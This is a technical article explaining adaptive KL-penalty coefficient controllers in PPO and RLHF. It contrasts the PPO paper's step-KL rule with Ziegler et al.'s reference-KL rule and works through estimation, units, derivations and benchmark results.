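# Adaptive KL Coefficient Controllers in PPO and RLHF, and Which Divergence Each One Targets

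## Background: three policies, two divergences and one symbol

An adaptive KL coefficient controller is a feedback rule used in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own behaviour. During training, the controller uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of another model. It compares the result with a target, then strengthens or weakens a penalty on that movement. The KL coefficient, usually written β, is the strength of the penalty.

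Two well-known rules fit this description, but they keep different distances near a target. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the widely used training algorithm PPO, adjusts β so that each update moves the model a set distance from its previous version. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) adjusts β so that the model settles a set distance from the language model it started as. Both rules are called "adaptive KL", use the letter β and were run with PPO, so neither the name, the symbol nor the algorithm distinguishes them.

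### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It writes a response by sampling a token from these probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating. In reinforcement learning, such a model is a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and the tokens are its actions.

In each round of training, the software takes a batch of prompts from a dataset, the model samples one or more responses to each prompt, and a scorer gives every response a reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scorer is a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which responses people prefer. For mathematics or code, the scorer can instead be a program that checks the answer. The reward usually applies to the whole response (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement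 Learning from Human Feedback*). The software subtracts a baseline, roughly the expected reward, to get the advantage. A gradient step then changes the model's parameters slightly, making sampled tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

To get more out of each batch, practitioners often take several gradient steps on it before sampling again. Lambert gives one to four steps as common practice, though DAPO, a 2025 recipe for reasoning models, takes sixteen. From the second step onward, the responses come from a slightly outdated model. PPO corrects for this with a probability ratio, which is the probability of a sampled token under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. The ratio is 1 at the first gradient step and moves away from 1 as the model changes.

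The correction alone does not stop the model from moving far from the policy that generated its data. Schulman and colleagues warned that repeated steps on the same samples often produce destructively large updates, and they tested two restraints. One is clipping, which removes the incentive to push a probability ratio outside a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. The other is a KL penalty, and the PPO paper's controller sets the penalty's coefficient.

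### Current policy, previous policy, reference model

Up to three versions of the model matter at any moment, and they change on different schedules.

The current policy is the model in training, with the parameters it has now. It changes at every gradient step.

The previous policy is the model before the current update. In simple PPO, it also generated the samples. It stays fixed during training on a batch, and then the current parameters replace it.

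The reference model is the model that the trained model should stay close to. It is usually frozen when reinforcement learning begins. Most often it is the instruction-tuned model, which has already learned from worked examples to follow requests, but Lambert notes in *Regularization* that an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning can also serve. Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and started the current policy as an exact copy of it, so all three policies are the same model at the start of such a run.

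The three policies separate quickly. In their text-continuation tasks, Ziegler and colleagues used 2 million sampled responses in batches of 1,024, with four gradient steps per batch. Training therefore updated the current policy about 7,800 times and the previous policy about 1,950 times, while the reference model stayed fixed.

Software does not have to run all three models at every update step. In the course code that accompanies his book, Lambert computes the sampled tokens' log-probabilities under the previous policy and the reference model once, straight after sampling, and stores them. Each update step then recomputes only the current policy's log-probabilities and reads the other two sets from stored arrays, which differ in form only by variable name.

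### KL divergence and its direction

For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, the KL divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over every outcome x. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. People often speak of "KL distance", but it is not a true distance, since swapping P and Q generally changes the answer.

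Take a model that must answer yes or no. Suppose the reference model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, and training has moved the current policy to 0.5 for each. With the current policy first,

KL(current‖reference) = 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats.

With the reference model first,

KL(reference‖current) = 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

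The weights come from the first argument, so each direction is most sensitive to outcomes that its first distribution makes likely. If the reference model had given "no" a probability of only 0.01, the first figure would have roughly tripled, to 1.61 nats, while the second would have risen to only 0.64. Putting the current policy first therefore makes the penalty large when that policy often produces text that the reference model would almost never produce. Lambert calls this direction the reverse KL, and it is the usual choice for a penalty against a reference model.

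When the two distributions are close, the direction of KL hardly matters. Between 0.50/0.50 and 0.52/0.48, both directions come to 0.0008 nats. This holds generally. Schulman (2020) points out in the blog post *Approximating KL Divergence* that a large family of divergences, including both directions of KL, have the same shape up to second order for small differences.

### Step KL and reference KL

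With three policies there are two divergences that a training run may want to limit.

Step KL is the divergence between the previous policy and the current policy. Schulman and colleagues wrote it with the previous policy first, KL[π_old, π_θ], and averaged it over the states in the batch. It starts at zero on each batch, because the previous policy has just been set to the current one, and grows as gradient steps accumulate.

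Reference KL is the divergence between the current policy and the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues wrote it as KL(π, ρ), with the current policy π first and the original language model ρ second. It reflects the net effect of every update since training began, so it can become large even if each update was small.

The two divergences differ in argument order, but this difference is secondary because step KL is normally small, and the two orders nearly agree for small divergences. In practice, the main difference is the model that the current policy is compared with. Step KL uses a snapshot from a few gradient steps ago, while the other divergence uses one from the start of training.

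A single run can limit both divergences, which Lambert discusses under the heading "Double Regularization". PPO limits the size of each step, and RLHF adds a penalty for distance from the starting model. Lambert also notes that many language-model runs take only one gradient step per batch. The previous and current policies are then identical when the software computes the gradient, so PPO's step limit has no effect and only the reference penalty restrains the policy. A KL penalty on the step has no effect either, because the divergence between identical policies is at its minimum, where its gradient is zero.

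### Estimating KL from sampled tokens

The sum in the definition has two terms when the answer is yes or no, but for a language model it has one term for every possible response. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the continuations in the text-continuation tasks of Ziegler and colleagues were 24 tokens long, so a single prompt has nearly 10^113 possible continuations. That is too many terms to compute the sum exactly, as Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) explain for language models in general in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*.

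The standard workaround uses responses already sampled during training. KL(P‖Q) is the average of log P(y) − log Q(y) over responses y drawn from P, so a sample average estimates it. A model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for each token given the text before it, so the response's log-probability is the sum of the token log-probabilities. The software therefore subtracts each sampled token's log-probability under Q from its log-probability under P and adds up the differences over the response.

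The estimate is right on average, but an individual estimate can be negative even though the true divergence cannot. In the yes/no example, a sampled "yes" gives log(0.5/0.9) = −0.588 and a sampled "no" gives log(0.5/0.1) = +1.609. Each occurs half the time, so the average is 0.511, the exact value. A negative estimate means only that the sampled response was more likely under the reference model than under the current policy. A logged KL below zero on a small batch may therefore be ordinary noise.

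The noise is largest relative to the true value when the divergence is small. Schulman compared two normal distributions, each with a standard deviation of 1. When their true divergence was 0.5 nats, the standard deviation of a single estimate was twice the true value; at 0.005 nats, it was twenty times. Estimating the divergence to within about 10 per cent would take some 400 independent samples in the first case and 40,000 in the second.

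He also proposed a replacement that is never negative, r − 1 − log r, where r is the token's probability under the second distribution divided by its probability under the one that generated it. In the yes/no example it gives 0.212 for "yes" and 0.809 for "no", which again average to 0.511. In his tests it was much less noisy at the small divergence and slightly less noisy at the larger one. Amini and colleagues caution that its variance is not guaranteed to be lower than the plain estimate's and can be far higher. Their alternative computes the exact KL over the whole vocabulary at each position of a sampled response, and they prove its variance is never higher than that of the plain estimate.

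All of these estimates depend on where the tokens came from. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a documentation page for the never-negative version, warns that the result is unbiased only if the tokens are samples from the distribution named as their source. The argument orders in the two papers therefore matter in practice. The previous policy generated the batch, so for step KL with the previous policy first, the batch remains a fair sample through all the gradient steps. Reference KL with the current policy first needs samples from the current policy, and strictly speaking, the batch provides those only until the first gradient step.

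### Nats per response and nats per token

Interpreting a KL figure also requires knowing its unit of text. Adding the token differences along a response gives nats per response, while averaging them gives nats per token. At 0.05 nats per token, a 100-token response has a KL of 5 nats and a 1,000-token response has a KL of 50 nats.

The meaning of a KL target depends on whether the divergence is summed or averaged over tokens. Ziegler and colleagues report a set of runs with a target of 8 nats for 24-token continuations, or a third of a nat per token. Using 8 as the target in software that averages over tokens would allow 24 times as much divergence. Using it in software that sums over 1,000-token responses would allow only about one-fortieth as much per token.

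Per-token KL can be averaged in more than one way. Suppose a batch holds one response of 10 tokens at 0.10 nats each and another of 90 tokens at 0.02 nats each. Averaging within each response and then across the two gives 0.06 nats per token, while pooling all 100 tokens gives 0.028. The mean of the two sums is 1.4 nats per response. Lambert describes the same choice of averaging for training losses in general, where it determines whether short or long responses carry more weight.

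### A penalty in the reward or in the loss

Once the software has a KL estimate, β can bring it into training by two routes.

The first is to subtract it from the reward. Ziegler and colleagues trained on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ),

where x is the prompt, y the response and r the reward model's score. With β at 0.1, a response that scores 2.0 and has a log-ratio of 5 nats ends up with 1.5. One with a log-ratio of −3 nats gains 0.3. The software treats the log-ratio as a plain number, just as it treats the score, and the number influences training only through the advantage: responses that stray from the reference model look less successful than their scores alone would make them.

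The other route adds the KL term to the loss, the quantity that the gradient steps reduce, and differentiates that term directly. The penalty in the PPO paper works this way, as does the one in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a later algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt and needs no learned baseline. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes both routes, which do not always produce the same gradient.

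Where the KL penalty is applied does not determine which divergence β multiplies. PPO and GRPO both add the penalty to the loss, but PPO penalizes step KL and GRPO penalizes reference KL.

### The parts of a controller

Every adaptive KL controller measures a KL divergence, compares it with a target, and adjusts the coefficient of a penalty.

| | KL it measures | What the target fixes | Penalty it adjusts |
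|---|---|---|---|
| PPO controller | step KL | how far one update moves the policy | step KL, in the loss |
| Ziegler controller | reference KL | how far the policy ends up from the starting model | reference KL, in the reward |

In both original designs, the measured KL is also the penalised KL, which closes the feedback loop. A program can instead measure one divergence and scale a penalty on the other without raising an error, but β then affects the measured divergence only indirectly.

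A controller also adjusts β in both directions. If the measured KL is too high, β grows and pulls the policy back; if it is too low, β shrinks and lets the policy move more freely. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes the Ziegler controller this way, and the PPO controller behaves likewise. The target is therefore a value to keep the KL near, rather than a ceiling. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), PPO's predecessor, instead sets an upper bound on the step KL, and any value at or below that bound is acceptable.

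So when a run sits at 2 nats with a target of 8, the controller keeps lowering β even though the KL is under the target, and the policy will probably drift further from the comparison model. But neither rule can itself push the policy away, because both multiply β by a positive factor, which can weaken the penalty but never turn it into a bonus. Any drift has to come from the reward or from noise in the gradient. If moving further would barely raise the reward, β can shrink towards zero while the KL stays below its target.

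## The PPO paper's controller: a target for each update, tested on simulated robots

The PPO paper's controller is meant to keep each batch informative by keeping the policy close to the one that generated it.

### How far one batch can carry the policy

The probability ratio in PPO's objective corrects only part of the mismatch between old data and a changed policy. It reweights the actions but not the situations in which they were taken. For example, a simulated robot that has learned to lean further forward reaches body positions that the batch barely covers. The batch's advantages also still measure how well each action worked when the previous policy chose all the later actions.

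Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, put a limit on the damage this can do. They start from a surrogate objective, which estimates the new policy's return (its expected total reward) using the states that the old policy visited. At the old policy, the surrogate has the same value and slope as the true return, so a small enough step that improves one also improves the other. To find out how small, they proved a lower bound:

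true return(new) ≥ surrogate(new) − C · KL_max(old‖new), with C = 4εγ/(1−γ)².

Here KL_max is the step KL in the state where it is largest, ε is the largest absolute advantage, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how quickly future rewards lose value. If the new policy equals the old one, the KL is zero and the two sides are equal. Any update that raises the right-hand side therefore raises the true return by at least as much. So the theory suggests penalizing step KL, with C as the coefficient.

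In practice C is far too large. With γ at 0.99 it comes to 39,600ε, so a KL_max of 0.01 nats subtracts 396ε. At that discount even an endless run counts for only 100 timesteps of reward, so the surrogate can gain at most 100ε, and the bound cannot guarantee that such a step helps, however good it is. The TRPO paper notes that this penalty would make the steps very small, and replaces it with a limit:

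maximise surrogate(new), subject to average step KL ≤ δ.

The limit applies to the average over states because a separate limit for every state would create too many constraints to solve.

In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues give another reason for TRPO's choice. It is hard to find one β that works well across different problems, or even throughout a single problem as learning changes it. Part of the difficulty is that the penalised objective subtracts β times a number of nats from an advantage in units of reward. Multiplying all the rewards by ten therefore requires a β ten times larger to produce the same update, whereas a limit of δ nats can stay the same.

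The constraint also has drawbacks. TRPO needs a quadratic approximation of the KL to compute each update, and it does not suit networks that share parameters between the policy and the value function, which predicts future reward. Lazić, Hao and colleagues later proved, in *Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021), that the constrained method can fail to converge even on simple problems where every constrained step can be solved exactly. A penalty requires only ordinary gradient steps, but β still has to be chosen.

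### Halving and doubling β

The PPO controller keeps the penalty, fixes a target for the step KL and lets β vary. In each update, the software makes several passes over the batch, taking gradient steps to maximise

L(θ) = average over t of [ r_t(θ) · Â_t − β · KL[π_old(·|s_t), π_θ(·|s_t)] ],

where r_t is the probability ratio, Â_t the estimated advantage and s_t the state at timestep t. Here β multiplies step KL. After the last gradient step, the software measures the average step KL over the batch, d, and compares it with the target, d_targ:

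- if d < d_targ / 1.5, it halves β;
- if d > 1.5 × d_targ, it doubles β;
- otherwise it leaves β alone.

The new β takes effect in the next update. Nothing reverses an update that went too far.

The robot policies in the paper output a Gaussian distribution over each joint's action. The KL between two Gaussians has an exact formula, so measuring it does not require sampled actions. If only the means move, each joint adds half the square of its mean's shift to the KL, with the shift measured in standard deviations. A step KL of 0.01 nats then corresponds to one joint's mean moving by 0.14 standard deviations.

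Suppose the target is 0.01, so that β stays put for readings between 0.0067 and 0.015. With β starting at 1, as in the paper, and invented readings, five updates might go like this:

| Update | β during the update | Measured step KL | Position | β for the next update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.032 | above the band | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.018 | above the band | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.009 | in the band | 4 |
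| 4 | 4 | 0.013 | in the band | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.005 | below the band | 2 |

In update 4 the step KL is 30 per cent over target and β does not change. Once a miss is large enough to double β, its size makes no difference. Step KLs of 0.018 and 0.032 both double β, and so would 3 nats. Repeated doubling covers a wide range quickly, since ten doublings take β from 1 to 1,024, so the starting value hardly matters, as Schulman and colleagues found. They chose the constants 1.5 and 2 heuristically and report that the algorithm is not very sensitive to them. RLlib, a reinforcement learning library, uses different constants.

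The band may be too narrow for a rule that doubles or halves β. Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, show that fully optimising the penalised objective moves the parameters by an amount roughly proportional to 1/β. For small moves, KL grows with the square of the distance, so doubling β should cut the step KL to about a quarter, but the top of the band is only 2.25 times the bottom. A KL of 0.016 would fall to 0.004, the rule would then halve β, and β would keep alternating without the KL ever landing in the band. A real update may stop well short of the optimum, which would weaken this effect, and Schulman and colleagues rarely saw updates far from the target.

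This loop involves only the current and previous policies. The networks start from random weights, so there is no earlier behaviour worth preserving and no reference model. The policy can therefore move any distance from its starting point in steps of the target size.

Heess, TB and colleagues at DeepMind used the same rule at a larger scale that year in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017). They trained simulated walkers, four-legged bodies and humanoids to cross obstacle courses, with the computation spread across many machines. On three simpler benchmark tasks, the method performed about as well as TRPO. Their notation differs from the PPO paper's. They write the coefficient as λ and use β_low and β_high for the edges of the band, so their β multiplies the target, not a penalty.

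### Seven tasks, three seeds, eleven settings

Schulman and colleagues compared the controller with clipping, with a fixed β, and with no clipping or KL penalty. They used seven tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Swimmer, Reacher and two in which a cart balances a pendulum. Each policy was a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units. Each run lasted one million timesteps, split into batches of 2,048. Each update made ten passes over one batch in minibatches of 64, for a total of 320 gradient steps. A run therefore had about 488 updates, and the controller could change β once after each.

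The PPO paper tested every setting on all seven tasks with three random seeds, which made 21 runs per setting. A run's score was its average total reward over the last 100 episodes, rescaled for each task so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result was 1.

| Restraint on the update | Setting | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.39 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
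| Clipping | ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Adaptive β on step KL | target 0.003 | 0.68 |
| Adaptive β on step KL | target 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Adaptive β on step KL | target 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Fixed β on step KL | β = 0.3 | 0.62 |
| Fixed β on step KL | β = 1 | 0.71 |
| Fixed β on step KL | β = 3 | 0.72 |
| Fixed β on step KL | β = 10 | 0.69 |

By far the largest difference is between some restraint and none. Without one, HalfCheetah ended up much worse than a random policy and dragged the average below zero. (In this table ε is the clipping range, unrelated to the ε in TRPO's bound.)

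The best adaptive setting beat the best fixed β by only 0.02, which could easily be noise, since there were three seeds per task and no published error bars. The controller also did not remove the need for tuning. Scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.74 across a tenfold range of targets, but only from 0.69 to 0.72 as fixed β went from 1 to 10.

A fixed β = 3 did about as well as the controller on these seven tasks, which fits poorly with the argument that no single β suits different problems. Advantage normalisation might explain this result. This common step in PPO software rescales each batch's advantages to a standard spread, which puts β on a similar scale in every task. The PPO paper does not mention whether these runs used it. A controller would probably matter more where reward scales differ and nothing corrects for the difference.

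Clipping at 0.2 scored best, but clipping at 0.3 scored lower than two of the three adaptive settings. Schulman and colleagues recommended clipping and kept the adaptive penalty in the paper as "an important baseline". They also noted that the two can be combined.

### Later tests against clipping

Most PPO users followed the recommendation, and a large study seemed to support it. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained over 250,000 agents on five MuJoCo tasks and found that clipped PPO was the best or among the best of the objectives they tried. Adding a KL penalty to clipped PPO brought almost no gain, perhaps because clipping already limits the step. But they did not test a KL penalty as a replacement for clipping.

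Hsu and colleagues looked for problems where clipping fails. Their main complaint is that clipping stops pushing a sampled action's ratio once it has left the allowed range, but doesn't pull it back. A single large gradient step can therefore carry the policy well outside the range and leave it there. With a KL penalty, the same step creates a strong opposing gradient, which pulls the policy back before the next round of sampling.

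One of their examples has 100 possible actions. Half give no reward, one gives a reward of 1, and the rest give about 0.5. Clipped PPO often raises the probability of the mediocre actions before it has sampled the best one, which makes the best one less and less likely to be sampled. It got stuck this way in about half the runs, while PPO with a KL penalty reliably found the best action. With 1,000 actions, PPO with the penalty succeeded in about 30 per cent of runs, and clipped PPO in less than 10 per cent.

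Hsu and colleagues tested the penalty on eight MuJoCo tasks, with ten runs each, and it did about as well as clipping or better on all but Humanoid. This result is for policies that used Beta distributions, which keep actions within fixed limits, instead of the usual Gaussians. They also compared the two directions of step KL, found them almost perfectly correlated throughout training, and saw little difference in reward. Because they fixed β at 3 throughout the MuJoCo tests, their results support the KL penalty but are not evidence about adapting β.

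Separate evidence suggests that clipping only loosely controls the size of the step. In the PPO experiments of *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice* (2020), the measured step KL was often well above the common target of 0.01, even with a learning-rate schedule and normalised advantages. Stopping the passes over a batch once the KL grew too large slowed learning considerably and did not always improve the result.

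Zentner, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Guaranteed Trust Region Optimization via Two-Phase KL Penalization*, went back to an adaptive β but adjusted it much more often. Their algorithm, FixPO, raises β after a gradient step if the largest step KL in the minibatch exceeds a third of a set limit, and lowers it if that KL is below a third. After each pass over the batch, a "fixup" phase checks every state and takes extra gradient steps on the KL term until no state exceeds the limit. This makes the limit a hard constraint, as in TRPO. On Walker2d, the fixup phase added 5 to 10 gradient steps on top of 160.

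FixPO generally matched or beat clipped PPO on six MuJoCo tasks and performed similarly to it on 50 simulated robot-arm tasks. Zentner and colleagues also tested the algorithm with parts removed, and these results are more informative about the controller. With β fixed at 10, FixPO did very well on HalfCheetah and moderately well elsewhere, but the reward fell sharply in some runs. They knew to try 10 only because β often settled between 5 and 20 in the adaptive version. Here adaptation was useful mainly for finding a workable β and keeping training steady. Without the fixup phase, rewards were higher on most tasks, but some runs did badly because the policy exceeded the limit.

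The newest direct test includes the original doubling and halving rule. Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, ran clipping at 0.2, a fixed β of 1 and the PPO controller with a target of 0.02 on five MuJoCo tasks. They used five seeds and one million timesteps per run. The final returns, averaged over seeds, were:

| Task | Clipping | Adaptive β on step KL | Fixed β on step KL |
|---|---|---|---|
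| HalfCheetah | 1,955 | 2,207 | 2,111 |
| Hopper | 2,598 | 2,236 | 2,616 |
| Walker2d | 3,717 | 3,639 | 3,995 |
| Humanoid | 660 | 553 | 342 |
| Ant | 2,193 | 159 | 16 |

On the first three tasks, no method has a clear lead. The penalties' higher returns on HalfCheetah are weak evidence of an advantage, because they vary by more than 1,000 from seed to seed. Clipping does best on Humanoid and Ant, which have more joints to control, and agents trained with the penalties barely learn on Ant. Adapting the coefficient helps on both tasks, a clearer benefit than any in the 2017 results, but on Ant the adaptive penalty still falls far short of clipping.

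Colletti and Holzinger attribute the gap to using one β for the whole batch. A β large enough to restrain the policy on the few samples where it has moved too far also restrains it on the many where it hasn't, whereas clipping acts on each sample separately. They prove that clipping has the same gradient as a KL-style term whose coefficient is zero for most samples and nonzero only where clipping would cancel the gradient. This equivalence is partly algebraic, because the coefficient has to be negative for samples with a positive advantage, which no ordinary KL penalty allows.

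Their explanation is plausible, but tuning may also have contributed. They tuned the settings on HalfCheetah, Hopper and a simple pole-balancing task, not on Ant or Humanoid. Hsu and colleagues also suspected that their penalty needed different settings for Humanoid. So far, clipping has the better record on the hardest standard robot tasks, while the KL penalty does about as well on easier ones and better on some problems designed to expose clipping's weaknesses.

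### Steering the learning rate instead

The PPO paper also used a similar feedback rule to adjust the step size of Adam, the optimiser that turns gradients into parameter changes. One baseline for clipped PPO was a plain policy gradient method with this adaptive step size. After each batch, Schulman and colleagues measured the KL between the original and updated policies. If it was above target, they lowered the step size, whereas the rule for β would have raised β. Clipped PPO beat this baseline on almost all the tasks. For their demonstration with 3D humanoids that run, steer and get up off the ground, Schulman and colleagues used clipped PPO with a step size that followed a KL target.

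Like the PPO controller, this version measures step KL, but it needs no KL penalty or β. A penalty specifically discourages changes to the policy's action probabilities, while a lower learning rate (step size) shrinks every part of the update.

The combination became widely used in robotics. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) used it to train a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes, with thousands of simulated copies learning at once. The robotics training library RSL-RL offers the same method, and its 2025 paper, *RSL-RL*, lists integrations with several major robot simulators, including NVIDIA's Isaac Lab.

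*Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) uses this library with typical settings. The KL target is 0.01. The software divides the learning rate by 1.5 when the step KL exceeds 0.02 and multiplies it by 1.5 when the KL falls below 0.005, keeping the rate between 0.00001 and 0.01. Clipping stays on at 0.2. *P3* (2026), also on robot learning, applies the same rule with a target of 0.02 and reports that without it, some algorithms collapsed abruptly late in training.

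## Ziegler et al.'s controller: a target distance from the original GPT-2

The simulated robots started with no learned behaviour to preserve, but Ziegler et al. started with GPT-2, which already wrote fluent English, and careless training could ruin that fluency. Their controller therefore regulates reference KL, the divergence between the policy being trained and the original GPT-2.

### A learned reward and a penalty for drifting

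The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In two style tasks, the model had to continue a book excerpt with text that was either positive and happy or vividly descriptive. In two other tasks, it summarised news articles or Reddit posts. Human labellers picked the best of four responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the reward model's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's responses. With β at 0.1, each nat of log-ratio therefore lowers the reward by a tenth of a standard deviation of the score.

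The reference model ρ was a modified version of OpenAI's released GPT-2. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues first trained it further on a collection of books. They also sharpened its probabilities by dividing its raw outputs by a temperature below 1 (0.7 for the style tasks), and used the result as ρ. In an informal test, ICLR Blogposts' *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, a guide to reproducing these experiments, found that leaving out the temperature made the KL rise faster than expected and hurt performance.

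Ziegler and colleagues used a KL penalty to keep the policy near the pretrained model, as Natasha Jaques and colleagues had done in earlier work. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, which discourages the policy from putting all its probability on a few responses. It also keeps the policy where the reward model is reliable, which matters because at least the first labels were for text sampled from ρ. In the style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task definition, because labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

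A bug reversed the learned reward, while the penalty still pulled the model towards natural language. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write it even when the prompt was innocent. The penalty kept the text fluent but did not measure whether anyone wanted the content.

### The best policy for a given β

The penalised objective has an exact solution, which shows how β and reference KL are related. For a single prompt, the objective is the expected score minus β times the reference KL:

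J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / ρ(y) ),

where the sums run over all responses y. Now define a new distribution by multiplying each response's probability under ρ by exp(r/β) and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π*(y) = ρ(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, with Z = Σ ρ(y) · exp( r(y)/β ).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β · log( π*(y)/ρ(y) ) + β · log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

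J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. Lambert calls π* the "reward-tilted reference". *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the objective to work on optimal control from 2005 and 2007.

The coefficient β sets how strongly the optimal policy favours higher-scoring responses. Suppose one response scores 1 point higher than another. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the original GPT-2's odds of producing the higher-scoring response over the other by e², or about 7. At β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

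A steeper tilt also means a larger reference KL. As 1/β increases, the KL of the optimum rises at a rate of 1/β times the variance of the scores under π*, so it never falls. A simple case gives a feel for the numbers. If the scores under ρ follow a normal distribution with variance 1, tilting shifts their mean from 0 to 1/β and leaves the variance alone, which gives

reference KL = 1 / (2β²) and mean score = 1/β = √(2 · KL).

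A reference KL of 6 nats then corresponds to β = 0.29 and a mean score of 3.5, and 10 nats to β = 0.22 and a mean score of 4.5. These figures are only illustrative, because real scores are not exactly normal and some of their variance comes from differences between prompts. They still show diminishing returns, since doubling the KL raises the mean score by only about 41 per cent.

For a fixed reward model, then, choosing β and choosing a reference KL are two ways of picking the same ideal policy.

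### From a fixed β to a fixed distance

Ziegler and colleagues found that models trained with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended up at quite different reference KLs, which made the models hard to compare. An exact optimiser with the same reward model and β would reach the same reference KL every time. The runs probably differed because training stopped short of the optimum, possibly at a different point in each run.

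Differences in KL between runs matter because a larger KL usually allows a higher score. If one method scores 3.5 at 6 nats and another scores 4 at 10 nats, the second may score higher only because it moved further from the original GPT-2. Holding every run at the same KL removes this ambiguity.

The same difficulty arises between models of different sizes. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that the same β produced different reference KLs at different model scales, and uses a controller with a KL target of 0.15 to make the comparison fair. With this controller, the median β for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ranged from 0.09 to 0.20 across lie detector settings, whereas an earlier study had used 0.1 throughout. The main findings also held with a fixed coefficient.

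### The rule and its speed

For some of their experiments, Ziegler and colleagues let β vary. After each batch, they computed the relative error in the reference KL and limited it to 20 per cent in either direction:

e_t = clip( (KL(π_t, ρ) − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 ).

They then multiplied β by a factor close to 1:

β_{t+1} = β_t · (1 + K_β · e_t), with K_β = 0.1.

With a target of 6 nats, a measured KL of 6.6 nats is 10 per cent too high, so the controller raises β by 1 per cent. It raises β by 2 per cent for any KL of 7.2 nats or more, and lowers it by 2 per cent for any KL of 4.8 nats or less. Unlike the PPO paper's controller, it has no range around the target in which β stays the same.

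The code that OpenAI released replaces the gain K_β with a ratio. As the reproduction guide prints it (though its accompanying text names the wrong policy), the rule is

β ← β · (1 + e · n / horizon),

where n is the number of responses in the batch and the horizon is 10,000. In the paper's style tasks n was 1,024, so n/horizon comes to 0.1024, which is the paper's gain of 0.1 after rounding.

Because of this ratio, the controller's speed depends on the number of responses rather than the number of updates. At full speed, β doubles after about 35,000 responses at any batch size. The released settings specify batches of 512 and a million responses in total, as shown in a patch by gwern (2019) in *Preference learning for ABC music generation*. The patch adapts the code to write folk tunes in a text notation and reduces the batch size to 18 so that training fits on two consumer graphics cards.

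| Settings | Responses per update | Largest change in β per update | Updates needed to double β | Updates in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, style tasks | 1,024 | 2% | 34 | 1,953 |
| Released code | 512 | 1% | 68 | 1,953 |
| Music patch | 18 | 0.04% | 1,926 | 55,556 |

The PPO paper's controller can double β after a single update. It takes four consecutive updates with the KL divergence above the target band to raise β tenfold, while Ziegler et al.'s controller, at the settings they used, takes about 114 updates, or 6 per cent of the run.

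A slower rule suits reference KL because reference KL accumulates, so a new β changes it only gradually, whereas step KL shows the full effect almost at once. A controller that doubled β whenever reference KL was too high would probably double it several more times before the policy had responded to the first change.

This controller weakens the penalty early in a run. The KL starts at zero, so the error is clipped to −0.2 and β falls by 2 per cent per update. If the KL takes 50 updates to reach 4.8 nats, β drops from the released starting value of 0.15 to about 0.055. The penalty is then only about a third as strong as at the start, and the policy may well overshoot its target.

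### A "proportional" rule that integrates

Ziegler and colleagues called their rule a "log-space proportional controller". In control engineering, a proportional controller sets its output according to the present error, while an integral controller sets it according to the sum of all past errors. Here the present error determines the *change* in β, not β itself. Taking logarithms gives

log β_{t+1} = log β_t + log(1 + K_β · e_t) ≈ log β_t + K_β · e_t,

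and adding up the changes since the start gives

log β_T ≈ log β_0 + K_β · (e_0 + e_1 + … + e_{T−1}).

The rule is therefore an integral controller acting on log β. *PowerGenie* (2026), a system that designs power-converter circuits, uses a variant that multiplies β by exp(α · (KL − target)). Each update then adds exactly α · (KL − target) to log β until β reaches a preset bound, though the paper also describes its rule as proportional.

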